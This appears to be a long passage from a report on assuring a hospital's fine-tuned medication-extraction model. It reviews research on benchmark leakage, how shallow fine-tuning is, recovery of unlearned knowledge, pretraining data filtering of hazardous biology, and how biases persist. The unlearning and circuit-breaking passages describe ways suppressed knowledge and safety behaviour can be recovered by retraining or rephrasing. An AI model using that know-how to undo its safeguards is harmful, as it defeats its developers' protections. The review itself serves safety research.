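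Public tests are the obvious problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways their questions get into training data. Suppliers may collect the test files from the web, or teaching materials and blog posts that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning sets can also contain the questions, and some developers add them on purpose to raise a score. Even restricted tests may leak when developers pool data or train one model on another's output, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

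Recent measurements of test leakage vary widely between models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models questions from 20 standard tests and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Two of them reproduced a programming problem including its original typo, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model produced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

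| Base model | Programming questions leaked (HumanEval) | School maths questions leaked (GSM8K) | Science questions leaked (OpenBookQA) | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

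The model with the best average drops to last place in the final column. That column may understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. But Qin and colleagues caution that finding no leaked questions does not prove that the training data were clean.

The problem appears milder in medical tests. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked fourteen models to reconstruct medical exam questions from the answer choices alone. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, although distinctive choices may sometimes have given the question away. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory does not seem to explain most of their scores. The exam format mattered much more. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without answer choices, which a discharge letter does not provide either.

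In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much exposure to a test's answers raises a model's score, using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four options, and nobody could work out the right one from the task itself. Singh trained pairs of adapters so that each saw the answers to a different half of the tasks, then compared the two on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, and restructuring them still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The adapters saw each answer many times, so we can't infer from these figures what a single appearance in pretraining would do. The results do suggest that an integrator can't make a public test safe by paraphrasing it.

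Detection software is not dependable enough to settle the matter either. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tried four detection methods on public tests that pair medical images with questions. Two of the methods also flagged contamination in an older, non-medical model that could not plausibly have been exposed to the test data. The other two gave more useful results, and neither found signs of contamination in one of the tests, VQA-RAD. A wider review of 55 studies, summarised in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no consistently reliable detection method.

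The better remedy is to use questions that the supplier could not have had. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common practice of keeping part of a test private and replacing its questions regularly. The developers of the medical model *MedAgent-R1* (2026) first compared public exam questions with their own fine-tuning data and found almost no overlap, but this check did not cover the pretraining data. They then had physicians write 100 new questions. The model scored 73.0% on these and 75.1% on average on the public tests, and the developers concluded that memorisation had not inflated its results. With only 100 questions, though, the margin of error is nearly nine points either way, so they could have missed moderate inflation.

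The hospital is better placed than most, because it produces new test material every day. A letter written after the hospital downloaded the model cannot have been in the supplier's training data. The hospital also has to keep the test independent of its own fine-tuning set. Doctors often copy a patient's drug history from one letter to the next, so the hospital should leave out of the test any patients whose earlier letters it used for training. A separate group of pharmacists should prepare the answers, without showing them to the people who train the model. Once the developers have adjusted the model in response to its mistakes on a batch of letters, that batch has become development data, and the next test needs new letters.

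## How deeply fine-tuning changes a model, and which capabilities remain underneath

Testing the hospital's model on new letters can show how often it misses a medication change, but not how much of its behaviour comes from the 12,000 training letters and how much from the supplier's training. The determination premise requires the letters to determine what the model does, and the displacement premise requires anything harmful in the inherited weights to be gone or unable to affect the model's behaviour. Both depend on how deeply fine-tuning changes the model. Researchers often call fine-tuning "shallow", but they use the word for at least four different findings.

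### Four meanings of "shallow"

- *Few weights or directions change.* Most of the model's numbers stay as the supplier left them, or they move only in a small number of coordinated patterns.
- *Few output tokens change.* Given the same text so far, the base model and the adapted model nearly always prefer the same next token.
- *Few examples suffice.* A small fine-tuning set produces most of the change in behaviour.
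- *The change is easily reversed.* A little further training, or a different prompt, brings the old behaviour back.

A model can have some of these properties without the others, and even changing few weights is different from changing few directions. A low-rank adapter with r = 8 can shift every entry of a weight matrix, but only in combinations of eight patterns. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, tends to do the opposite. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it changes a small share of the weights, but in nearly every direction available. When the researchers froze all the other weights and repeated the training, they got essentially the same model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same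 contrast with low-rank adapters.

The hospital could therefore prove that its adapter is under 1% of the model's size without knowing how differently the model answers. To assess determination, it would learn more from knowing how much the examples contribute and which outputs they change. To assess displacement, it mainly needs to know whether the old behaviour can come back.

### How much data pretraining is worth

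There is a formula for the relative contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning, at least in one setting. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others from pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict Python equally well. The results fitted a simple law:

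D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set, in characters of Python.
- D_T is the *effective data transferred*, the number of extra characters of Python that pretraining was worth.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.
- k, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. For English text followed by Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

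The model's total effective data is D_F + D_T, so the fine-tuning set's share is D_F / (D_F + D_T).

Take a model with a billion parameters, roughly the largest size in the study, for which N^β is about 2,630. With a small fine-tuning set of 300,000 characters,

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 2,630 ≈ 484 million characters,

and the fine-tuning share is about 0.06%. With a large set of 300 million characters, D_T rises to about 1.68 billion and the share to about 15%.

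Hernandez and colleagues also fitted the law to models pretrained on an equal mix of English and code in languages other than Python. The exponent β stayed the same, but k and α changed.

| Pretraining data | k | α | Fine-tuning share, 300,000 characters | Fine-tuning share, 300 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.06% | 15% |
| Half English text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.02% | 8% |

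In the second row the fine-tuning set contributes a much smaller share, although the set is unchanged. An integrator that doesn't know what the supplier trained on can't work out this share from its own data.

The formula is weaker evidence against the determination premise than it seems. The share measures how much data pretraining saves, judged by average prediction error, not the fraction of the model's answers that come from pretraining. A small Python dataset might completely determine how a model lays out its code while adding almost nothing to its grasp of programming.

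The law also has a narrow range. Hernandez and colleagues tested it only for next-token prediction on Python. The fit holds where the fine-tuning set is at most a tenth of the data needed to get within 1% of the best achievable error. They say it is unclear whether a similar law would hold for other pairs of data sources or for supervised fine-tuning. With the hospital's figures (8 billion parameters, and 12,000 letters of about 2,000 characters), the law gives a fine-tuning share of about 1%. That number means very little, because the coefficients describe a move from English to Python and the hospital's model is much larger than any in the study.

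In at least some small models, a huge fine-tuning set did not cancel the effects of pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest pretrained models ended up worse at Python than models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a fresh model would have needed to come close to its best performance. They call this *ossification*, and suggest that weights can become unable to absorb new information well. They didn't try hard to overcome it through training, and larger models may behave differently. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) looks instead at how much pretraining can help. It defines a *transfer gap*, which is loosely the most that pretraining could contribute to a task if the supplier had unlimited data.

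### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples and found that it followed instructions well. In their paper, *LIMA*, they proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

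Other early results were similar. Lin and colleagues got a pretrained model to follow instructions with a well-designed prompt, without further training. In comparisons, models usually preferred the same next token before and after being trained to follow instructions. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training in particular was only a few tokens deep, because it mostly affected the opening words of a reply.

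Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change from fine-tuning was superficial. They counted a change as superficial if they could reproduce it by adjusting only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of token. The base and trained models differed most in about the first ten tokens of a response, and adjusting the last layer reproduced nearly all of those differences. It also recovered, on average, 58% of the improvement on a school maths test and 78% of the improvement on a test of truthfulness. The rest of the maths improvement needed changes deeper in the network.

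The hypothesis soon met objections. Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that a model learned the right format from as few as 100 examples, but that its reasoning kept improving as they added more. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar result in a model with a billion parameters, where a little fine-tuning on the form of an answer was enough to teach the form, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the hypothesis wrong because later training does much more than set a style. But he agrees that the base model determines most of what the final model can do, because he thinks later training draws out potential that is mostly already there.

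Much of the disagreement came from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurement. Let θ be the weights of a model, T a task and δ a target score. They define the complexity of the task, given the model, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

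The program must include whatever adapts the model, such as compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, so different ways of adapting a model can be compared by program length in bits. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

Some of the programs were tiny. Before adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths questions. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, to 72.2%. A program that size holds less information than a few paragraphs of text. It is too small to contain general instructions for reading and solving maths problems, so the ability must have come almost entirely from the pretrained weights.

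High scores sometimes required much longer programs. The smallest model, SmolLM3, kept improving on the same questions until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After the supplier's post-training, though, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Part of that drop in length may be because both suppliers had included training data for these tests in post-training. All the lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

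The determination premise is doubtful if a few hundred bytes can bring out an ability that they are too few to describe. The hospital's letters may likewise bring out an ability to read medical English that the model did not learn from them.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects them

Suppliers and some integrators now train their models extensively with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If any later training could replace what pretraining left in the model, this would be a likely candidate.

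The evidence is mixed on how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. A common measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model trained with reinforcement learning usually does better than its base model on one attempt, but with many attempts the base model often catches up or overtakes it. This suggests that the training makes the model produce good solutions more often without giving it new ones.

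Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied how reinforcement learning improves a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. On 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, using the trained model's token only where the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its score to 13.2%.

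Changing a few tokens changed the answers a lot, because the base model continued from text that included each borrowed token. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. So an integrator can't be reassured just because its adapted model agrees with the base model on 96% of tokens. In a discharge letter, a single differing token could decide whether the system flags a drug as stopped.

Other researchers think reinforcement learning does add abilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) points out that a base model given many attempts may reach a right answer through bad reasoning. When the researchers counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues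 that training can teach a model to combine simple steps it already performs into long solutions that the base model never produced.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue for classifying post-training by whether the model could already produce a behaviour in a realistic number of attempts, rather than by the name of the method. Training *elicits* a capability if it makes behaviour that was already within reach more reliable, and *creates* one if it brings new behaviour within reach, for example through search, tools or new information. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, depending on where its examples come from.

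Their mathematics also shows how the base model's preferences survive. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. With that penalty, the ideal trained model gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the β in the transfer law), and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Because p₀ multiplies the reward term, the base model's preferences carry over unless the reward outweighs them. Suppose the base model assigns a wrong answer 1,000 times the probability of the right one, and β is 0.1. The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one only if its reward is higher by more than 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.69.

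Supervised fine-tuning in its basic form has no such penalty, and a model that fitted its examples perfectly would reproduce them whatever p₀ had been. But the examples cover only certain prompts. Li and Liu note that if the examples contain no instance of the desired behaviour, training does not push the model towards it. For a letter unlike any of the 12,000, the hospital's model must rely on some mixture of what it learned from those letters and what it had learned before.

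### Wrappers over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to abilities that fine-tuning was supposed to remove. They used small models whose abilities they knew exactly.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to count how often a given letter appeared in a string, almost entirely using the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* in strings where *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. The fine-tuned model did well on strings with this pattern but badly on others, and it appeared to have lost the ability to count *a*.

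The ability to count *a* was still in the model after fine-tuning. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons from a gently fine-tuned model, it could count *a* again and got worse at the new task. They could also read the count of *a* from the model's internal state with a simple linear classifier. Jain and colleagues call the small transformation that fine-tuning had added a *wrapper*. The hospital's model could develop a similar wrapper if it learned to rely on the headings in a template.

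The researchers repeated the idea with models that write simple children's stories. They trained a model on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned it to stop writing them, and then trained it to write them again. For comparison, they took a model that had never seen stories with twists and taught it to write them. With one of their three fine-tuning methods, both models started at the same point:

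| Further training steps | Twists, after earlier removal | Twists, never learned before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models would have scored the same on a test before the further training. Their difference appeared only after that training, so a tester who looks only at a finished model's outputs would miss it.

These were toy models, and Jain and colleagues didn't expect every ability in a large model to fit this pattern so clearly. Researchers still use the idea, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety training as often creating a wrapper of this kind, which is one reason refusals are fragile.

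### Relearning after unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is training that tries to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. It is a deliberate attempt to make the displacement premise true, so its results are a good guide to what ordinary fine-tuning could achieve by accident.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of success. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let θ be the weights, and let U be the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

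I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could work out the answer from the weights that remain.

Researchers couldn't directly compute how much knowledge remained in a model's weights after unlearning, so they tested for it. They took sets of independent facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning the year of one event shouldn't help the model guess the year of another, so any improvement on the 157 had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

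They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the hospital's. In every case where the knowledge came from pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. With one method, most of the knowledge came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to badly damage the model's other abilities.

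Knowledge from fine-tuning was easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. When Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. They tried this with only one set of facts. If the result holds more widely, it is awkward for integrators, because the fine-tuning material they checked would be less firmly fixed in the model than the pretraining material they never saw.

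Supposedly deleted knowledge can sometimes be recovered without supplying related facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on supposedly deleted topics more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. If a supplier has tried to remove a topic from a model, a hospital could therefore partly undo the removal by training the model on discharge letters, even if none of them mention the topic.

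Stronger unlearning can damage the model's other capabilities. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) studied six methods and reports that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly. Because the study covered several methods, the difficulty seems general rather than specific to one technique.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

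A supplier can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the unwanted material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this with suppressing the knowledge later. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data, and others on data from which filters had removed documents on potentially dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers then applied *circuit breaking*, a later form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted topic, to the unfiltered model. They measured the result with questions on harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind.

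Filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well on ordinary tests, with little or no loss of general ability, but filtering was more resistant to further training. Fine-tuning on general encyclopaedia text unrelated to the topic quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of it. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens from the withheld field, more than ten times as much as the later methods could.

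This is a serious problem for an assurance argument based on the fine-tuning data. Two base models could pass the same tests when the hospital downloads them, then behave differently after the same fine-tuning on the same letters. The difference would come from the supplier's data, so even a perfect review of the letters would not reveal it.

In other experiments, the effects of filtering were less durable. Two of these experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual medical words and phrases during pretraining instead of removing whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions,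 and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtered model needed about 13 times as much medical text to regain its lost knowledge as a model that had undergone a standard form of unlearning.

A thirteenfold increase can still leave a small number, though. *DETER* (2026) measured relearning in models of up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. When the researchers also trained the model against medical text throughout pretraining, it needed 2.09 million tokens. The hospital's 12,000 letters, at 500 tokens each, contain 6 million tokens, which is more than either amount.

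The difference between 100,000 and 300 million tokens probably has several causes. The models differed in size, and *DETER* measured average prediction error, which may fall quickly as a model learns the vocabulary and style of a field. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions, which require particular facts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that predict the properties of proteins, is consistent with this explanation. A model pretrained without some of the data still performed worse on viral proteins after ordinary fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning included some viral data. Once the researchers trained it on the withheld data, they could measure no gap.

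Filtering has two other limits that matter for displacement. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the withheld information when it was in the prompt, so an assistant that can search the web or read outside documents could get back much of what the supplier left out. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Earlier attempts to filter toxic text produced models that were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can find, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact.

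### When training does remove something

Later training may still destroy an ability. Forgetting is common. For example, the model of Gekhman and colleagues lost accuracy on familiar questions after long training on new facts. The model may have lost the old facts, or it may just have stopped producing them. Its lower accuracy doesn't show which happened, since the models in the relearning experiments also had low scores until they were retrained.

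Jain and colleagues found deeper changes in some experiments. In a model they built to count one letter, a larger learning rate (bigger weight adjustments at each step) moved the model's attention away from that letter, but only when the fine-tuning strings contained no convenient pattern to exploit as a shortcut. Fine-tuning seems to favour wrappers when the learning rate is small and the data contain shortcuts, but it can alter the computation itself when neither is true.

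Heavy continued pretraining is stronger still. When an integrator trains every weight on billions of tokens of clinical text, the process is much closer to the original pretraining than to a typical fine-tuning run, so the wrapper experiments are a weak guide to the result. It probably overwrites a good deal. But the ossification result suggests that the old training can still affect the model, and the integrator would have billions of tokens to check instead of 12,000 letters. Without a relearning test, the integrator also couldn't tell which abilities it had overwritten.

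The clearest success comes from *distillation*, in which a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing teacher model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, started with a small model that had learned English and Korean, and another of the same design that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They also trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the same teacher.

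Once all three models behaved alike, the researchers trained each on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly. The student that had started from random weights learned at nearly the same slow rate as the model that had never seen Korean. The student had copied the teacher's behaviour without acquiring its old ability, because the student's own weights had never held it. The same approach worked when the teacher had undergone ordinary, reversible unlearning, although the result depended on how well the unlearning had worked.

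This is good evidence that the starting weights matter separately from the outputs. It also shows that displacement is achievable, although starting with random weights means repeating much of a training run. Lee and colleagues developed a less compute-intensive version that mixes noise into the old weights before distillation. Its strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power. A supplier that already distils its large models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step with little extra computation.

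The hospital could hardly do this for a general-purpose model. It might use its adapted model to label a very large archive of letters, then train a small new model on those labels that only lists medication changes. The new model would have no leftover general abilities to revive. But it would learn any mistakes in the labels, so if the adapted model confused two drug names, the new one would probably confuse them too.

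## Biases and tendencies that pass from pretraining into the adapted model

Besides abilities, pretraining can give a model *dispositions*, which are tendencies that appear across many situations and can affect everyday work. Suppose the hospital's model learned from its pretraining text to associate tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, with women. It might then miss a dose change in a letter about one of the few men who take the drug. The displacement premise holds only if fine-tuning on the letters prevents such misses.

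Researchers have tested this most directly on image classifiers, because they can give a model a known bias, fine-tune it on clean data and measure how much of the bias remains. Two of the main studies seem to reach opposite conclusions.

### Biases that survived clean data

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) asked whether a pretrained model's biases would persist if a developer fine-tuned someone else's model on a small data set with every misleading pattern removed.

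In one experiment, researchers trained a network to sort photographs of celebrities' faces into old and young. The training set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men, so the network learned to associate men with old age. They trained a second network on 2,500 photographs from each of the four groups. Then they fine-tuned both networks on the same new photographs, again with 2,500 from each group. The first network remained more sensitive to gender than the second, even when the researchers let every layer change. An integrator who checked the 10,000 new photographs would have found them balanced, and could not have told from them which network had first been trained on the skewed set.

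Researchers pretrained a network on pictures in which people often appeared with dogs but never with cats, then fine-tuned it on pictures of 485 dogs and 485 cats without people. After fine-tuning, the presence of a person in a test picture still strongly affected the network's answer.

Salman and colleagues exaggerated the bias on purpose in those experiments, but they also looked for biases already present in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One ImageNet category is chain-link fences, and a network trained on the collection tends to answer "chain-link fence" when a picture contains a chain-like pattern. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, none of which is a fence. When they laid a chain pattern over the test images, the fine-tuned network's answers shifted heavily towards one of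 the ten categories. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was unaffected, and someone reviewing only CIFAR-10 would have had no reason to look for this bias.

### Correcting a bias that the developer knows about

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that biases carry over, though less reliably. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, which made it highly sensitive to gender, and three others on tasks less tied to gender, such as spotting hats. They fine-tuned all four to recognise each of eleven facial features, using 1,024 photographs per feature. The network pretrained on gender ended up more biased than the others for four features (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased for the other seven.

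More fine-tuning data closed the gap. The choice of starting network stopped mattering at around 512 photographs for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. Inheritance was stronger when the feature was closely tied to gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to see than gender.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the mix of photographs. They measured the difference between men and women in the rate of false alarms, such as reporting eye bags that were not there. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random photograph with the feature higher than one without it. In the test set, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The table shows the results for MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, as the researchers raised that share in the fine-tuning set by using different photographs or by giving more weight to some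 of the ones they had.

| Women's share of eye-bag photographs | AUC, different photographs | Extra false alarms for men, different photographs | AUC, reweighted photographs | Extra false alarms for men, reweighted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test set | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

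A modest change to the data removed most of the bias with little loss of accuracy. The results were noisier on everyday scenes, but the researchers found a mixture that worked there too. For chairs, moving from 20% to 40% cut the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 with no loss of AUC. With only 128 photographs of faces, they needed stronger changes.

The method also helped with groups that were underrepresented in the pretraining data. One network was pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer parts of the world, and tested on household objects from Dollar Street, a more varied collection. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, its top five guesses included the right label only 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network with more geographically varied pretraining. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more images, brought the ImageNet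 network to 21.7%. In a similar test on twelve pairs of facial features, raising the share of the underrepresented feature from 10% to 30% closed the gap for six pairs with 128 photographs and for eight with 1,024. The correction often works, but an integrator can't assume it has worked without measuring.

### Why the two studies differ

Wang and Russakovsky, who trained every layer of their networks, suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most layers. When Salman and colleagues planted an artificial bias, balanced fine-tuning data removed it only if they let all the layers change. This is a reason for caution when integrators use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights in place, although adapters can change a model's behaviour much more than retraining its last layer can.

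Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because the age, dog and fence biases all survived full training. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results either. The balanced set of faces was more than twice as large as the set of 4,096 photographs that was enough in the eye-bags case, and CIFAR-10 was larger still.

The studies also tested somewhat different things. Salman and colleagues compared a biased start with a clean one, while Wang and Russakovsky looked for a mixture of data that made the gap small. A network could have a small gap and still be slightly more biased than one with a clean start. The age network had also learned its shortcut on the same task it was later fine-tuned for, whereas Wang and Russakovsky corrected general-purpose networks. A shortcut that already fits the new task is probably harder to remove.

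The most important difference for an integrator is that Wang and Russakovsky knew gender was the problem. They had a gender label for every photograph, measured the errors for men and women separately, and tried eleven mixtures to see which worked best. The developer in the fence example had none of this information.

There is a mathematical reason why it matters so much. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, analysed a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Let w₀ be the weights left by pretraining. If the fine-tuning inputs don't vary in every possible direction, training ends at

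ŵ = w* + P w₀.

Here w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and P w₀ is the part of the pretrained weights at right angles to every fine-tuning input. Each training step adds multiples of the fine-tuning inputs to the weights, so fine-tuning cannot change that part.

Suppose a classifier of this kind decides whether a sentence reports a medication change, and one of its features is the presence of a brand name that appears in none of the 12,000 letters. The feature is zero in every training example, so fine-tuning leaves its weight at the pretrained value. If that weight is −3, a sentence that would otherwise score 2 scores −1 when it contains the brand name. The classifier converts a score s into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the probability of a medication change falls from 88% to 27%. Adding more letters would not change the weight unless some of them contained the brand name.

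The formula explains much of what happened to the image classifiers. The pictures of dogs and cats contained no people, so fine-tuning had no direct way to correct the network's response to people. The photographs that Wang and Russakovsky used did contain both men and women. The formula explains the balanced faces less well, since they also included both men and women and the age bias survived. In a deep network the layers interact, and several sets of weights may fit the same photographs, so the starting weights can still influence which set training reaches.

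This also clarifies the limit of the determination premise. In the simple classifier, the fine-tuning data fully determine the response to inputs made up of features that varied in training. When an input includes other features, the supplier's weights also affect the response. Their influence may be good or bad, and it is often the reason for using a pretrained model.

### What pretraining can't repair

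Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether a base model can compensate for faults in fine-tuning data. They compared pretrained image classifiers with classifiers trained from scratch that did equally well on familiar pictures. Pretraining helped a good deal when the test pictures were altered in a way not seen in the fine-tuning data, such as being tinted or turned upside down. It barely helped when the fine-tuning set contained a misleading pattern, such as a tint that happened to go with certain labels. On new photographs that closely resembled the old ones, the best of 55 pretrained networks gained only 1.8 points. The hospital therefore can't rely on the base model to undo a bias in its own letters, such as one from the template with a heading for medication changes.

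The same researchers showed that a good corrective set can be small. In a large collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women have blond hair but only 2% of the men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair tends to rely on gender. The researchers edited pictures of women to change only the hair colour, so that nothing else in the picture could predict the answer. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on just 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning on the whole original collection. The network also performed well on men, although none appeared in the 64 images. Networks trained from scratch needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy.

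For the hospital, the equivalent would be pairs of letters that are identical except for the patient's sex, with the same list of medication changes. A few dozen such pairs might do more to fix the tamoxifen problem than thousands of ordinary letters, but someone has to think of the problem before writing them.

### Bias in language models

Text is harder to rebalance than photographs. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on two tasks. One was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to flag abusive comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The known problems were that the model recognised surgeons less often if their biographies had originally used "she", and that it wrongly flagged harmless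 comments that mentioned certain groups, such as gay people.

Much of the evidence supports the integrator's reliance on fine-tuning data. When the researchers reduced the bias in the pretrained model before fine-tuning, the finished classifier hardly changed, and male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be classified correctly. A version with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. A 10% rise in the share of women within an occupation in the fine-tuning set was associated with a 6.5% rise in the rate of correct answers for women relative to men. Once the researchers controlled for this share, the bias of the pretrained model explained very little.

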